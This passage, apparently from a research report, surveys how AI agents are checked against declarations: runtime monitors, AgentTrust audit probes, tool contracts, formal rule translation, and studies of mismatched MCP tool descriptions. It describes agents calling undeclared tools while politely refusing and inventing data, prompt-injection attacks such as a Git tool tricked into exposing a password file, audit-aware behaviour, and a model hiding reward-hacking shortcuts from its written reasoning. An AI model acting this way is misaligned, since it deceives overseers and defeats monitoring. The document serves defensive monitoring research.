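In the mail example, a blocked attempt puts the automaton in "violated", and it never leaves that state. If the system blocks every action while the verdict is "violated", the agent can no longer summarise or show anything. A cautious trustor may want exactly that, and model-carrying code works this way. ContrAgent instead removes the rejected call from the monitored trace, so the mail agent would be back in "has mail" and could carry on. It also sends the agent a short message that names the rule and, where possible, suggests what to do instead. Restarting the automaton would be a mistake because it would erase the record that the agent has already read the mail.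 Ferrando similarly warns against losing the record of an approval or its withdrawal.

Blocking guarantees compliance only under fairly strict conditions. Ferrando's proof requires every action with an effect to pass through the gate, one at a time. The gate must reject every action that would break the rule, and must also block when the monitor crashes or times out. Without the one-at-a-time condition, two requests could both pass a check that should have allowed only one.

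In another scripted test, Ferrando combined two monitors. One required approval and a recent backup before any repair, and blocked reports that the application had labelled as secret. The other checked the destination and text of outgoing reports. The agent attempted 34 tool calls, six of them unsafe. Each monitor alone let two unsafe calls through, while the pair stopped all six and blocked none of the safe ones. The test showed that the two kinds of check complement each other, but its inputs were hand-picked, so it is weak evidence of how often they would succeed in ordinary use. With monitors that did no real checking, the added delay was small. A guarded tool call took about 0.3 milliseconds with no monitor, 0.6 with one and 1.2 with eight.

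### How well ContrAgent performed

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision* tested ContrAgent both as a live guard and as a judge of recorded runs. The live test used SOPBench, a benchmark in which customer-service agents must follow written procedures. An agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted 40 tasks in each of seven areas, including banking and healthcare. The procedures permitted some tasks and forbade others.

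| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly stopped | Extra time per task (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure included in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.91 s |
| Second language model judging each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

The prompt and the second model were about as safe as ContrAgent, but they also stopped much legitimate work. The gap widened as procedures got longer. On tasks with ten or more constraints, the agent with the procedure in its prompt completed only 18% of permitted tasks. With a weaker model, prompting stopped 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still stopped 98% because its verdicts do not depend on the agent's ability to follow instructions. The weaker agent did complete fewer permitted tasks, 68% on average.

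The same contracts did worse when replayed over recorded SOPBench runs. ContrAgent detected about 75% of 5,435 unsafe traces, and only 55% of those from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model in the live test. The paper attributes the misses to rules missing from the contracts, not to errors in reading the traces. The live figure of 98% is therefore probably a poor guide to how much the contracts would catch elsewhere. The false alarm rate was below 1% for 19 of the 23 models and at most 4.5% for the others.

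A second replay used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in emails and other material that an agent reads. Across 22 models, ContrAgent reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3% and interfered with 0.8% of legitimate tasks. This result benefited from contracts that used the benchmark's own reference solutions to determine which recipients were legitimate. In 82% of the attacks that still succeeded, the agent made no malicious tool call. It might, for example, have put the attacker's text in its reply to the user, which a monitor of tool calls does not check.

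Results on τ²-bench, another set of customer-service tasks, depend heavily on which rules a contract includes. Judged by outcomes alone, Claude 3.7 succeeded on all four attempts at between 25% and 60% of tasks, depending on the area. When ContrAgent also required full compliance with the procedures, the figure fell to zero in every area. Most violations were of a single rule, which forbids writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the figures rose to 59%, 26% and 19%.

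In all of these tests, a language model drafted the contracts from the benchmarks' policies or task descriptions, and people reviewed them. The contracts are therefore closer to a trustor's rules than to an agent's declaration. The checking works the same way for both, but the tests didn't measure how good a contract an agent's own maker would write.

### When the declaration is a digital twin

The declaration can also be an executable model of the agent, such as a digital twin. *Leveraging Runtime Verification for the Monitoring of Digital Twins* (Hallé, Soueidi and Falcone, 2023) describes two ways to check a real system against its twin. Engineers can extract rules that always hold for the twin and check the real system against them, without running the twin. Any violation is then a genuine difference, but the monitor misses differences that the rules don't cover. Alternatively, the twin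 and the real system can receive the same inputs while a monitor compares their outputs. This comparison needs some tolerance, because sensors are imprecise and events that occur almost together may appear in either order.

An architecture from 2019 takes the second approach and adds a check of the twin itself. Cioroaica, Di Giandomenico and colleagues, in *Towards Runtime Monitoring for malicious behaviors detection in Smart Ecosystems*, were concerned with control software that a vehicle downloads while in use, for example to join a convoy. Such software might contain a logic bomb, malicious code that stays dormant until a particular event, so testing it before installation is not enough. The software therefore arrives with a twin, and the vehicle proceeds as follows:

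1. It records the current state of its own systems and its surroundings.
2. It runs the twin in a simulation that starts from that state and moves faster than real time. Models of the other components react to the twin's decisions, and an evaluation program looks for harmful effects.
3. If the simulation turns up a problem, the vehicle switches to a safe fallback without running the real software.
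4. Otherwise, the twin's results become the specification, and a monitor compares the real software's behaviour with them.
5. If the software departs from the specification, the monitor can disconnect it and bring the vehicle to a stop.

The simulation serves the same purpose as the policy check in model-carrying code. It gives weaker assurance because it covers only the situations it runs, while the policy check considers every trace the model permits.

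The monitor checks both the content and the timing of each decision, as a pair (decision, Δt). If no result arrives within the safe interval, the vehicle has to treat the software as potentially malicious and take countermeasures. This makes sense on a road, where a correct decision to brake may come too late to help. But a late result is weak evidence of malice, because unfamiliar hardware might also change the timing of non-malicious software, as Cioroaica and colleagues note.

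The twin must also be unable to detect that it is in a simulation, because a malicious twin could then behave well there and badly on the road. Cioroaica and colleagues concede that nobody can guarantee this for arbitrary software. They propose limiting the twin to something like a table of values, which gives an expected range of outputs for each combination of present and past inputs. Such a table has little room for hidden logic, but it may be too crude to describe complicated behaviour. They report no experimental results for the proposed architecture, and its monitor compares only inputs and outputs, not the steps between them.

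### Monitoring obligations between agents

Unlike a vehicle, which can observe the software it runs, companies that deal with each other through software agents often have to rely on reports. Researchers on multi-agent systems study such dealings in terms of *norms*, which are obligations, permissions and prohibitions that agents can break. In *Monitoring Compliance with E-Contracts and Norms*, Modgil, Oren and colleagues describe each norm by its type, the agents it applies to, the condition that activates it, the condition that must then hold, and the condition that ends it. Their monitor tracks a norm through five states: abstract, activated, violated, not violated and expired.

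One of their examples is a workshop that must repair an aircraft engine within seven days of receiving an order. The order activates the norm. The required condition is that the workshop has repaired the engine or still has time left, so the norm begins as "not violated". If the monitor receives a report of the repair on the fourth day, the norm expires as fulfilled. If it has received no report when the deadline passes, the norm moves to "violated" and then expires. The monitor has to test for violation before it tests for expiry. Otherwise, the norm would go straight from "not violated" to "expired", and the monitor would record the missed deadline as met.

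Other norms allow recovery after a violation. A driver who must keep left violates the norm while on the right and complies again after moving back, so the verdict can change many times in one journey. The mail automaton does not allow recovery, because nobody can unsend a message.

In the engine example, the monitor's evidence of a repair is a message from the workshop itself. Modgil and colleagues point out that the workshop can send this message without touching the engine. Similarly, a supplier that is the only source of news about a customer's payment can have the customer punished by not reporting it. They propose that the parties agree in advance on what counts as compliance and which observers they trust to report it. For example, a bank could confirm a payment. The mail monitor should likewise take the event "show" from the program that displays the summary, not from the agent's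 claim to have displayed it.

Dastani and colleagues note that monitoring takes effort and that an agent asked to watch others may have strategic reasons to report inaccurately. They also found that most systems of this kind assume a monitor without building one. Their options for a monitor that cannot distinguish compliance from violation are to obtain more information or to weaken the norm until the monitor can detect every violation of it. If the mail monitor could not observe summarising, the weaker declaration would be that the agent reads before it shows, and never sends.

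## How are AI agents checked against declarations written in ordinary language?

A monitor can check the rule "at most 1,000 bytes" by counting, but the declaration "Look up current weather conditions for cities" has to be interpreted first because it has no exact boundary. Tomorrow's forecast is arguably not a current condition, and a village is arguably not a city. A user who asks whether to take an umbrella wants the weather without mentioning it. A language model can interpret the declaration during each check, or a person or program can translate it into exact rules and check the agent's runs against them.

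### Red Hat's AgentTrust

The weather sentence comes from the agent card that Red Hat uses to demonstrate AgentTrust, a tool that leaves the interpretation to language models. In shortened form, the card contains:

```
name:         Weather Agent
skill:        weather_lookup
description:  Look up current weather conditions for cities
example:      What's the weather in London?
tags:         weather, temperature, forecast
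```

The tag "forecast" fits poorly with "current" in the description, so even this short card leaves room for argument.

AgentTrust reads the card and generates three kinds of test request, which it calls probes:

| Kind of probe | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| In scope | The weather in Paris | Answer, using its weather tool |
| Out of scope | Scheduling a meeting for 2pm tomorrow | Refuse |
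| Near miss | Boston's total snowfall last winter | Refuse, because a past total is not a current condition |

Near-miss probes use the vocabulary of the agent's real work but ask for something outside it. Red Hat reports that violations cluster in these probes, and gives the UV index as an example of a topic close enough to weather that the agent may answer when it shouldn't. But many people would count the UV index as a current weather condition. Each near-miss probe relies on one interpretation of the agent's card, and if that interpretation is too narrow, AgentTrust will penalise the agent for a reasonable answer.

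AgentTrust sends each probe as an ordinary user message. A language-model judge (a model prompted to grade another system's output) then scores the reply from 0 to 1, using separate grading instructions for each kind of probe. If the auditor has access to the agent's internals, AgentTrust also retrieves the agent's tool calls from MLflow, which records the steps an AI application takes. The tools called during in-scope probes form a baseline of the agent's normal tool use, and a judge decides whether each one fits a declared skill.

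The judge's score for the reply is the starting point, and the tool calls can lower it:

- If the calls show no violation, the score stands.
- If the agent used a declared tool on an out-of-scope request, AgentTrust halves the probe's score.
- If the agent answered an in-scope request from memory instead of calling its usual tool, the probe scores zero.
- If the agent called an undeclared tool, the probe scores zero and so does the agent's entire trust score.
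- If a tool returned an error, AgentTrust leaves the probe out, because the fault lies with the infrastructure.

An agent that passes 19 of 20 probes and makes one undeclared call in the other gets the same trust score as an agent that fails all 20.

### Three ways the weather agent can fail

One of the three patterns of violation Red Hat describes is *scope leakage*, in which the agent takes on a request it should refuse. For example, when asked for the best hiking trails near Denver, the weather agent calls its get_weather tool and returns the weather along with some trail recommendations. If the judge had scored that reply 0.4, the final score would be 0.2. The reply deviates from the card, but a user planning a hike might well be pleased with it.

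*Behavioural-textual divergence* is harder to excuse. It occurs when an agent politely declines an out-of-scope request, so the judge gives the reply a high score, but the trace contains calls to undeclared tools. For instance, an agent asked to schedule a meeting might read the user's calendar before explaining that it only handles weather.

In *parametric override*, the agent answers a legitimate request using what its model learned in training. For example, when asked about the weather in Tokyo, it describes the city's general climate without calling get_weather. The reply may sound helpful, but it contains no current information.

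An auditor who reads only replies will miss some of these failures. In an experiment on a simulated customer-support desk, Mohammadi (*trajectory-judge*, 2026) copied correct runs by a scripted agent and introduced one fault into each copy. Four of the six types of fault, such as issuing a refund without checking that the customer was eligible, left the final reply unchanged. A judge that read only the request and the reply flagged runs with these faults just as often as the matching correct runs, at rates between 34% and 76% depending on the type of fault, so it was not detecting the faults.

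The same model caught all 200 of these faults when Mohammadi gave it every step and told it to check each one, and it flagged none of 100 correct runs. It was still poor at checking the reply itself, and reliably caught only one of the test's four invented promises to the customer. It therefore makes sense that AgentTrust checks text and tool calls separately, but much depends on which model is the judge, since a smaller one flagged every correct run. Both were small open models, so a leading model might do better, but faults in real agents could also be harder to spot than scripted ones.

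### Where the audit can go wrong

AgentTrust builds its baseline from observed behaviour, so it can miss tools that an agent rarely uses. Suppose the weather agent has a storm-warning tool that it calls only when a storm is near. If no in-scope probe names a city with a storm, the tool never enters the baseline. When the agent later calls it, AgentTrust may treat the tool as undeclared and reduce the trust score to zero. Red Hat acknowledges that a baseline is hard to build for agents with dozens of tools. AgentTrust can also make the opposite mistake and fail to flag an agent that always answers from memory, because such an agent may never establish a pattern of tool calls to compare its answers against.

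*SkillSentry* (2026) first derives a list of permitted behaviour for an agent skill from the skill's description, the user's inputs and the deployment policy. A document formatter, for example, may read the selected document but not search for passwords. SkillSentry then runs the same task with and without the skill in an isolated environment. If the agent searches for passwords in both runs, the skill isn't the cause. Comparing the runs helps to attribute an action correctly, but the list of permitted behaviour still depends on a sensible reading of the description.

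A language-model judge may also share the agent's mistakes. If both models treat last winter's snowfall as current weather, the judge will approve the violation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or share a developer or architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more similar as models become more capable. Using a judge from another developer is therefore a sensible precaution, but a more capable judge is not necessarily more independent. Changing the type of judge may not help much either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and a different kind of automated grader. These results come from other tasks, such as multiple-choice questions, so it is unclear how often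 an agent and its judge misread a declaration in the same way.

The grading instructions can fail even when the judge detects the problem. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. The automatic quality gate caught two of the nine recurring problems that human reviewers found in one batch of conversations, and none of the 23 defects in another. Yet the judge had often described such problems in its notes. In a set of 220 conversations, 114 notes concerned order confirmation or the contents of the cart. The rubric had only three categories (intent, brand voice and personalisation), and the judge filed 113 of those notes under brand voice. None of them stopped anything, because the company had not connected the gate to the judge's scores.

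Many of the defects Zhang and colleagues describe appeared only over several turns. For example, a customer said "confirm my order" and the agent had lost track of the order. AgentTrust currently tests single exchanges, so it would miss a user who gradually gets the weather agent to do other work.

AgentTrust audits agents after they act, so it cannot stop an undeclared call, and a good score covers only the requests AgentTrust sent. An agent that recognised these probes could behave well during the audit and differently afterwards, much like a malicious digital twin that detects a simulation. Red Hat names live interception as the next step.

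An unrelated system with the same name, *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026), already intercepts each tool call before it runs and returns "allow", "warn", "block" or "review". It looks for dangerous actions, such as a command that would delete a user's files, and does not compare the call with a declaration. The weather agent's call to a harmless calendar tool would probably pass Yang's check and fail Red Hat's.

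### Translating prose into exact rules

Exact rules can keep the language model out of the verdict, even if it helps to write them. In *VIGIL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a system of the same name in which a language model turns a skill's written rules into formal statements about tool calls, and a solver then checks the run against them. They compared it, on the same 152 runs of agents using skills, with a judge that read the whole run and decided for itself.

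| Method | Violations caught (of 72) | Harmless runs flagged (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Language-model judge | 48 | 5 |

Both methods used Claude Opus 4.6, so a newer judge might narrow the gap. The advantage came mainly from violations spread over several steps, such as when an agent used a file it should have validated first. On AgentDojo, where a single call usually reveals the violation, the two methods performed almost equally.

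VIGIL's false alarms often came from translation errors. One skill restricted *bulk* changes to a calendar, but the model dropped the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged an agent that had moved a single appointment. The solver had applied the mistranslated rule correctly. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that a translator can also omit a clause or add one that the original text does not support.

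Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured how often such rules are defective. Their source texts were policies for customer-service agents, not the agents' own declarations, but the translation problem is the same. A language model proposed 79 rules from an airline's policy and 53 from a retailer's, and 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the retail rules could not work as written. One rule, based on an instruction to authenticate users before doing anything else, blocked every tool until the user had authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication.

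A simple program found these defects by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their inputs. It could not find a rule that worked but had the wrong meaning. A telecoms policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, and the model turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by replaying the rule over recorded runs in which the agent had succeeded. The rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests.

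After these repairs, violations of the airline's encoded rules fell from 66.3% of the calls that changed something to 2.6%, and each decision took microseconds. But in AgentDojo's simulated Slack workspace, the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. Many of these tasks required the agent to use names or addresses it had found by reading, but the rules allowed only those the user had mentioned.

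### ToolContractGate: one contract for each tool

*ToolContractGate* (Gupta, 2026) leaves the interpretation to people, who write a contract for each tool. A program compares every request with the contract before the tool runs. The contract includes a version number and a digital fingerprint of the approved OpenAPI file, a standard description of a web service's operations and inputs. An operator who approves one version of a weather tool therefore doesn't automatically approve later versions with the same name.

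The program makes ten checks:

| Check | Fails if | Default response |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | No contract exists under the name given | Block |
| Version | The contract does not allow the requested version | Block |
| Tool name | The request names a different tool from the contract | Block |
| Permissions | The request lacks a required permission | Block |
| Input | The input does not fit the required format | Block |
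| Source file | The OpenAPI file did not match its fingerprint at startup | Block |
| Side effects | The request declares stronger effects than the contract allows, such as writing instead of reading | Block |
| Confirmation | The contract requires confirmation and the request states that there was none | Block |
| Size | The input exceeds the size limit | Warn |
| Audit class | The request declares a less sensitive category than the contract does | Hold for review |

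In *shadow mode*, ToolContractGate runs all ten checks and records what it would have decided, but lets every call through. An operator can use the record to find legitimate calls that the contracts would have blocked, and correct the contracts before enforcing them.

Gupta tested the program on 45 constructed cases. It detected all 35 unsafe cases, blocking 29, holding three for review and issuing a warning for three. It also allowed all ten safe cases. Checking the input format alone detected only eight of the unsafe cases. A decision took 0.18 milliseconds on average. The unsafe cases break the same rules that the program checks, so the perfect score mainly confirms that it works as designed. Ten safe cases are too few to estimate a false alarm rate, and the test involved no live agents.

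ToolContractGate also relies on each request's description of itself. If a request omits its side effects, the program skips the side-effect check. Every check will still pass if a tool keeps its name, inputs and read-only label while the server behind it starts to write records. Gupta suggests behavioural probes as one remedy, which would reintroduce something like Red Hat's audit.

### Behaviour contracts: several acceptable outcomes

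The behaviour contracts in *Agentic Behavior Engineering* apply to a whole task and accept any of several outcomes. A contract for the weather agent could accept a current reading with its source and time, a report that the weather service is down, or a question about which Springfield the user means. It would reject climate averages presented as today's weather. The agent could consult two weather services in either order, unless the contract specified the order.

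Ordinary code checks whatever it can test exactly, such as permissions and whether a cited source exists. A language model grades the rest, such as whether an explanation fits the evidence, and experts compare its grades with their own. A run must pass both the code checks and the model's grading. If a grader can't reach a conclusion, the verdict is "indeterminate", which counts as a failure for safety rules and for rules on when the agent must decline to answer. For rules about quality, the method leaves such runs out of the calculation and reports them separately.

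Each contract comes with a library of test situations, including borderline cases like Red Hat's near-miss probes. Unlike those probes, the situations are written with help from product and domain experts. Before anyone tests the weather agent, these experts could decide whether it should answer questions about the UV index and record the decision in a numbered version of the contract.

Because a language model can respond differently to the same request, the method repeats each test three to five times and counts it as passed only if every attempt succeeds. Even an agent with a 98% chance of succeeding on each independent attempt would pass five in a row only about 90% of the time.

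Behaviour contracts also treat missing information differently from AgentTrust. If the weather service returns an error and the agent invents a temperature, AgentTrust leaves that probe out of the score, so the agent isn't penalised. A behaviour contract can require the agent to report that it has no reading, and fail the agent if it doesn't. The paper demonstrates the rule with a program that allocates 600 kilowatts of demand between two data centres. One had 400 kilowatts available and the other's record was missing. An ordinary version of the program treated the missing record as zero and reported a shortage of 200 kilowatts, while the version written to the contract reported insufficient evidence.

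That program contained no language model, and the paper's other case study uses invented figures, so neither measures how well behaviour contracts work for AI agents. Their likely strengths and weaknesses are easier to see by applying all three methods to the weather agent:

| What the agent does | Red Hat's AgentTrust | ToolContractGate | Behaviour contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls get_weather for a question about hiking trails | Halves the probe's score | Allows the call | Fails the run if the contract excludes such requests |
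| Calls an undeclared tool, then politely refuses | Reduces the whole trust score to zero | Blocks the call if no contract covers the tool | Fails the run as an unauthorised action |
| Describes Tokyo's climate from memory | Gives the probe zero | Has no call to check | Fails the run if the contract requires live data |
| Invents a temperature after a tool error | Leaves the probe out | Allows the call and does not check the reply | Fails the run if the contract requires the agent to admit missing data |

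ToolContractGate catches the least here because it checks only whether a call is permitted, but it is the only one of the three that doesn't need a language model to judge compliance. Behaviour contracts could catch the most if somebody has written the right rules, but writing them takes domain experts' time, which the paper describes as the usual bottleneck. AgentTrust needs only the published card, a way to send messages and, if possible, access to tool calls, so it may be the only practical option for a trustor dealing with a stranger's agent.

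## How accurate are real declarations?

A runtime check can be only as good as the declaration it relies on. In 2026 several research teams measured how well published declarations match the software they describe. They found that about one in ten MCP tools has a description that conflicts with its code. Most agent skills list no tools, and most of the lists that exist are incomplete.

### Tool descriptions and the code behind them

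Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 MCP servers written in Python and compared each tool's description with its code. They illustrate a mismatch with a tool whose description mentions only looking up the weather, but whose code also saves the city to a usage history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. The developer may have had harmless reasons for this. But an AI agent chooses a tool by its description and doesn't see the code, so neither the agent nor its user would know that the tool keeps a record.

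The formal definition covers what a tool does for the user (its functions) and what else it changes or uses along the way (its effects). Let Φ_claim be the functions that the description states or implies and Φ_act the functions in the code. Let Ψ_claim and Ψ_act be the disclosed and actual effects. A tool is inconsistent if:

Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act, or Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim

The functions a tool declares have to match its actual functions exactly, so a description can be wrong by claiming too much or too little. For effects, a tool fails only if it has one it didn't declare, so a tool that warns it may delete files but never does still passes.

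Shi and colleagues divide inconsistencies into seven types, which they illustrate with variations on a file-search tool:

| Type | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Overclaimed function | Search local and cloud files by name | Searches local files only |
| Undeclared function | Search local files by name | Searches cloud storage as well |
| Misclaimed function | Search local files by name | Deletes the named file |
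| Ambiguous function | Process local files | Searches local files by name |
| Undeclared effect: heavy resource use | Search local files by name | Indexes the whole disk first |
| Undeclared effect: changed state | Search local files by name | Opens the folder's permissions to every user first |
| Undeclared effect: data leak | Search local files by name | Uploads the query to a remote server as well |

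Overclaimed functions are a form of over-declaration, and undeclared functions and effects are forms of under-declaration. A misclaimed function is both, and an ambiguous description is too broad.

The DCIChecker program starts from a tool's main function and follows its calls to other functions in the same project, up to three levels deep. It also lists sensitive operations, such as network requests. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then compares the collected code with the tool's description twice. One prompt asks whether the two are consistent, and the other asks whether they are inconsistent. If the answers conflict, the model weighs the two explanations in a third prompt and decides.

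The results depend heavily on the direction of the question. On 400 real tools that people had labelled, the first prompt alone found only 47% of the inconsistencies. The second found all of them, but about a fifth of the tools it flagged had no inconsistency. Any audit that relies on a language-model judge could have the same weakness if its prompt puts the question in only one direction.

DCIChecker flagged 1,907 tools, or 9.93% of the total. That total includes 2,170 tools that had no description to check. Among the 17,030 tools with descriptions, the share was 11.2%. Mismatched functions made up 75.2% of the flagged cases, and undeclared side effects made up the other 24.8%. The most common single type was the overclaimed function, at 35.4%.

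Overclaiming often just wastes the agent's time, but it can be dangerous if the missing function is a safeguard. One tool for placing orders on a financial exchange is described as prompting the user to approve each order, but its code submits the order without asking. Other tools have undeclared effects. A tool for "local" PDF conversion uploads the document to an outside service, and a tool that supposedly just repeats a message adds a secret key to its reply.

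About 35% of the servers had at least one inconsistent tool, but 183 servers (8.3%) accounted for 60.3% of all the cases. A trustor who finds one inconsistent tool on a server therefore has some reason to check that server's other tools.

### How accurate is the checker?

Shi and colleagues tested DCIChecker by having people examine 200 tools it had flagged as inconsistent and 200 it had passed. Eight of the flagged tools were consistent, and five of the passed tools were inconsistent. DCIChecker's precision (the share of flagged tools that are inconsistent) was therefore 96.0%, and its recall (the share of inconsistent tools that it flags) was 97.5%.

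The recall figure is too high for the whole collection because flagged tools made up half the sample but only about a ninth of the tools DCIChecker examined. If DCIChecker missed inconsistencies at the same rate, five in 200, across the 15,123 tools it passed, it missed about 380. Its recall across the whole collection would then be closer to 83%, and about 13% of the described tools would be inconsistent. This estimate is rough because it is based on only five misses, but the published share of inconsistent tools is probably a little low.

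A second test used 280 tools whose descriptions and code a language model had deliberately made inconsistent, with people choosing the best examples. DCIChecker caught 263 of them. Fourteen of the 17 it missed had ambiguous descriptions, which makes sense because people might also disagree about when a description is too vague.

DCIChecker never runs the tools, so "actual" behaviour in this study means what a language model concludes from the code. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviour depends on run-time conditions. Their sample also includes only Python servers, which make up about 40% of working MCP servers.

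### The tools that agent skills list

In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared the optional "allowed-tools" lines in skill headers with the contents of 6,309 skills from two marketplaces, skillsmp and ClawHub. A language model read every file in each skill and inferred what the skill could do, such as run shell commands or connect to the network.

| | skillsmp | ClawHub | Both |
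|---|---|---|---|
| Skills with a readable header | 3,865 | 2,196 | 6,061 |
| Skills that list any tools | 382 (9.9%) | 388 (17.7%) | 770 (12.7%) |
| Share of those lists that understate what the skill can do | 31% | 88% | 59% |

Authors on ClawHub were more likely to provide a list, but their lists were much less complete. Across both marketplaces, 39% of the lists included something the skill did not appear to need, and 157 of those were also incomplete. Only 166 of the 770 lists (22%) matched the skill's contents. Authors tended to leave out shell commands and network access, and to include file reading that the skill didn't need.

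The survey is better evidence that the field works badly as a declaration than that 59% of these authors misrepresented their skills. The field pre-approves tools but restricts none, so a careful author may leave the shell off the list because the user ought to approve each command. An incomplete list misleads a trustor who reads it as a full account of the skill, but the user still gets a prompt before the agent uses an unlisted tool. An overlong list has a more direct effect, because it removes prompts for tools the skill doesn't need.

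The figures also depend on the model's judgement of what each skill can do. The model judged that half of all the skills could run shell commands. When Pandey and colleagues had an agent run nearly all of the skills in a sandbox, they recorded shell use for only about one in twelve. One session exercises only part of a skill, so this lower figure neither confirms nor refutes the model's judgement.

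The sandbox runs offer some support for the main finding. Of the skills that listed tools, 91 used at least one of the capabilities under comparison, and 54 of those used one that their author had not listed. But most skills had no control run. Among those that did, the agent used the shell even in the control runs, so some of the unlisted activity may have come from the agent rather than the skill.

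Metano Labs, where three of the survey's five authors work, builds the scanner that produced these results. The survey's human reviews checked whether the scanner missed malicious skills, not whether it identified capabilities correctly. The sample also excludes, by design, the most popular skills and the unused ones, so the percentages may not hold for either marketplace as a whole.

### Why older platforms had the opposite problem

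According to Pandey and colleagues, earlier studies of Android apps, browser extensions and voice assistants found that developers mostly asked for more permissions than they needed. They suggest that skills differ because the older platforms enforced their permissions and the skill format doesn't.

Enforcement removes under-declaration but leaves over-declaration in place. If an Android developer forgets to request camera access, the app fails when it tries to take a picture, so the developer notices and adds the request. If the developer requests access but the app never uses the camera, the app still works and nothing prompts a correction. Without enforcement, a skill can use the shell even if its list omits it, so its author may never discover the omission.

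The explanation is plausible, but the survey did not test it. The reversal could also arise because Android requires apps to declare permissions, while the list in a skill is optional. ClawHub accounts for about three-quarters of the understated lists, so the reversal may also partly reflect how people publish there. A better test would be to enforce the declarations and see how they change. If systems like AgentBound, which confines an MCP server to its declared capabilities, became common, developers should start declaring more than they need if this explanation is right. Their declarations would then have fewer gaps but would also rule out less behaviour.

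The frequent overclaiming in MCP descriptions is consistent with this account because it concerns tools' functions, not their access. Developers have much more reason to advertise what a tool can do for users than which files it can open.

### Behaviour that emerges only at run time

A description can also state a tool's purpose fairly but omit what the tool does in a particular run. In *My Credentials, Please*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found an example in Anthropic's MCP server for Git, a system that tracks changes to a project's files. Its git_add tool marks files for inclusion in the next saved version, but the code did not check that a file belonged to the project. An attacker who could influence the file name, perhaps through a document the agent was reading, could therefore make the tool add a file of passwords from elsewhere on the computer. A second tool, which shows pending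 changes, would then reveal the contents.

In ordinary use, git_add did what its name suggests, and the extra access appeared only with a hostile input. Huang and colleagues therefore consider a tool at fault if an attacker could make it touch anything beyond the files justified by its description and setup. They confirmed 150 such cases by running the tools.

Huang and colleagues also report that 787 of 4,806 MCP servers (16.4%) could access files although their main purpose was something else. This is a much weaker signal, since a server that remembers a user's preferences, for example, has to store them somewhere. They use the figure only as a coarse screen for servers to examine more closely.

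Skills leave even more of an agent's behaviour unspecified, because the agent writes its own commands while following the instructions. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) measured how far those commands differ from the documentation. They had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 follow 39 skills from ClawHub, each from a different publisher, in disposable containers. A program sorted both the agent's commands and the code blocks in each skill's main document into 33 classes of consequence, such as deleting data or reading credentials.

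| How the agent's command compares with the document | Commands | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Appears word for word | 2 | 1.4% |
| Differs in wording, but its class appears in a code block | 92 | 63.9% |
| Belongs to a class found in none of the code blocks | 50 | 34.7% |

For example, the agent would check that a program was present before installing something, or split one documented step into several. In one case the document gave a single command to download a script and run it. When that failed, the agent downloaded the script to a file and read it first, which is arguably more careful.

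The 50 commands in the last row are less alarming than they sound. All fell into a generic class, "shell execution", which the program uses for any command that fits none of its more specific rules. Taneja and Weber had also selected skills whose code blocks contained at least one command from a more specific class. For example, if a document's only code block downloads and runs an installer, even a harmless command to list files would count as a new class of consequence. The program also ignored the document's prose, which may have described some of these steps. In this sample, the agent never produced a command from a more severe class than those in the document.

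The study therefore gives strong evidence that an agent's exact commands can't be predicted from its documentation, but little evidence that agents do dangerous things their documentation omits. A monitor that treated the documented commands as the declaration would flag nearly everything the agent did.

The documents also contained actions that the agent never attempted. In a second test, Taneja and Weber chose skills that document an action many organisations forbid, usually downloading and running a script. The agent tried such an action with 23 of 53 skills, compared with only 4 of 54 in an earlier version of the test. Taneja and Weber think the earlier figure was lower mainly because the agent couldn't execute its commands, so it spent its few turns working out what was wrong and never reached the installation. The same kind of document can therefore lead to quite different behaviour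 in different environments. Taneja and Weber work for Pheo, which makes a product for controlling agents' actions at run time, but they have released the test program and the recorded commands.

The remedy for a mismatch depends on its cause. If a PDF tool uploads documents that it claims to process locally, the developer can correct the description or remove the upload. But a skill's documentation can't list every command an agent might invent, so a usable declaration for an agent has to state limits or acceptable outcomes instead, as behaviour contracts do.

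### An AI agent's account of its own actions

AI agents also describe their own behaviour. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and that text can serve as a declaration of what the agent is about to do. An agent's final report comes too late to be a declaration in the strict sense, but a monitor can compare it with the trace in the same way.

Google has published evidence that training can make a model's written reasoning less complete. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run with a penalty for *reward hacking*, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task as intended. The penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from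 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

During the same run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. A monitor that searched for those words would have reported a large improvement, even though features of the model's solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

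This was a small run that did not contribute to any production model, so the percentages may not apply to models in use. Still, Google treats the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the result and adds another reason for caution. An earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, could control its written reasoning better than any other model at the time. A model with that ability could in principle leave out an intention and still act on it.

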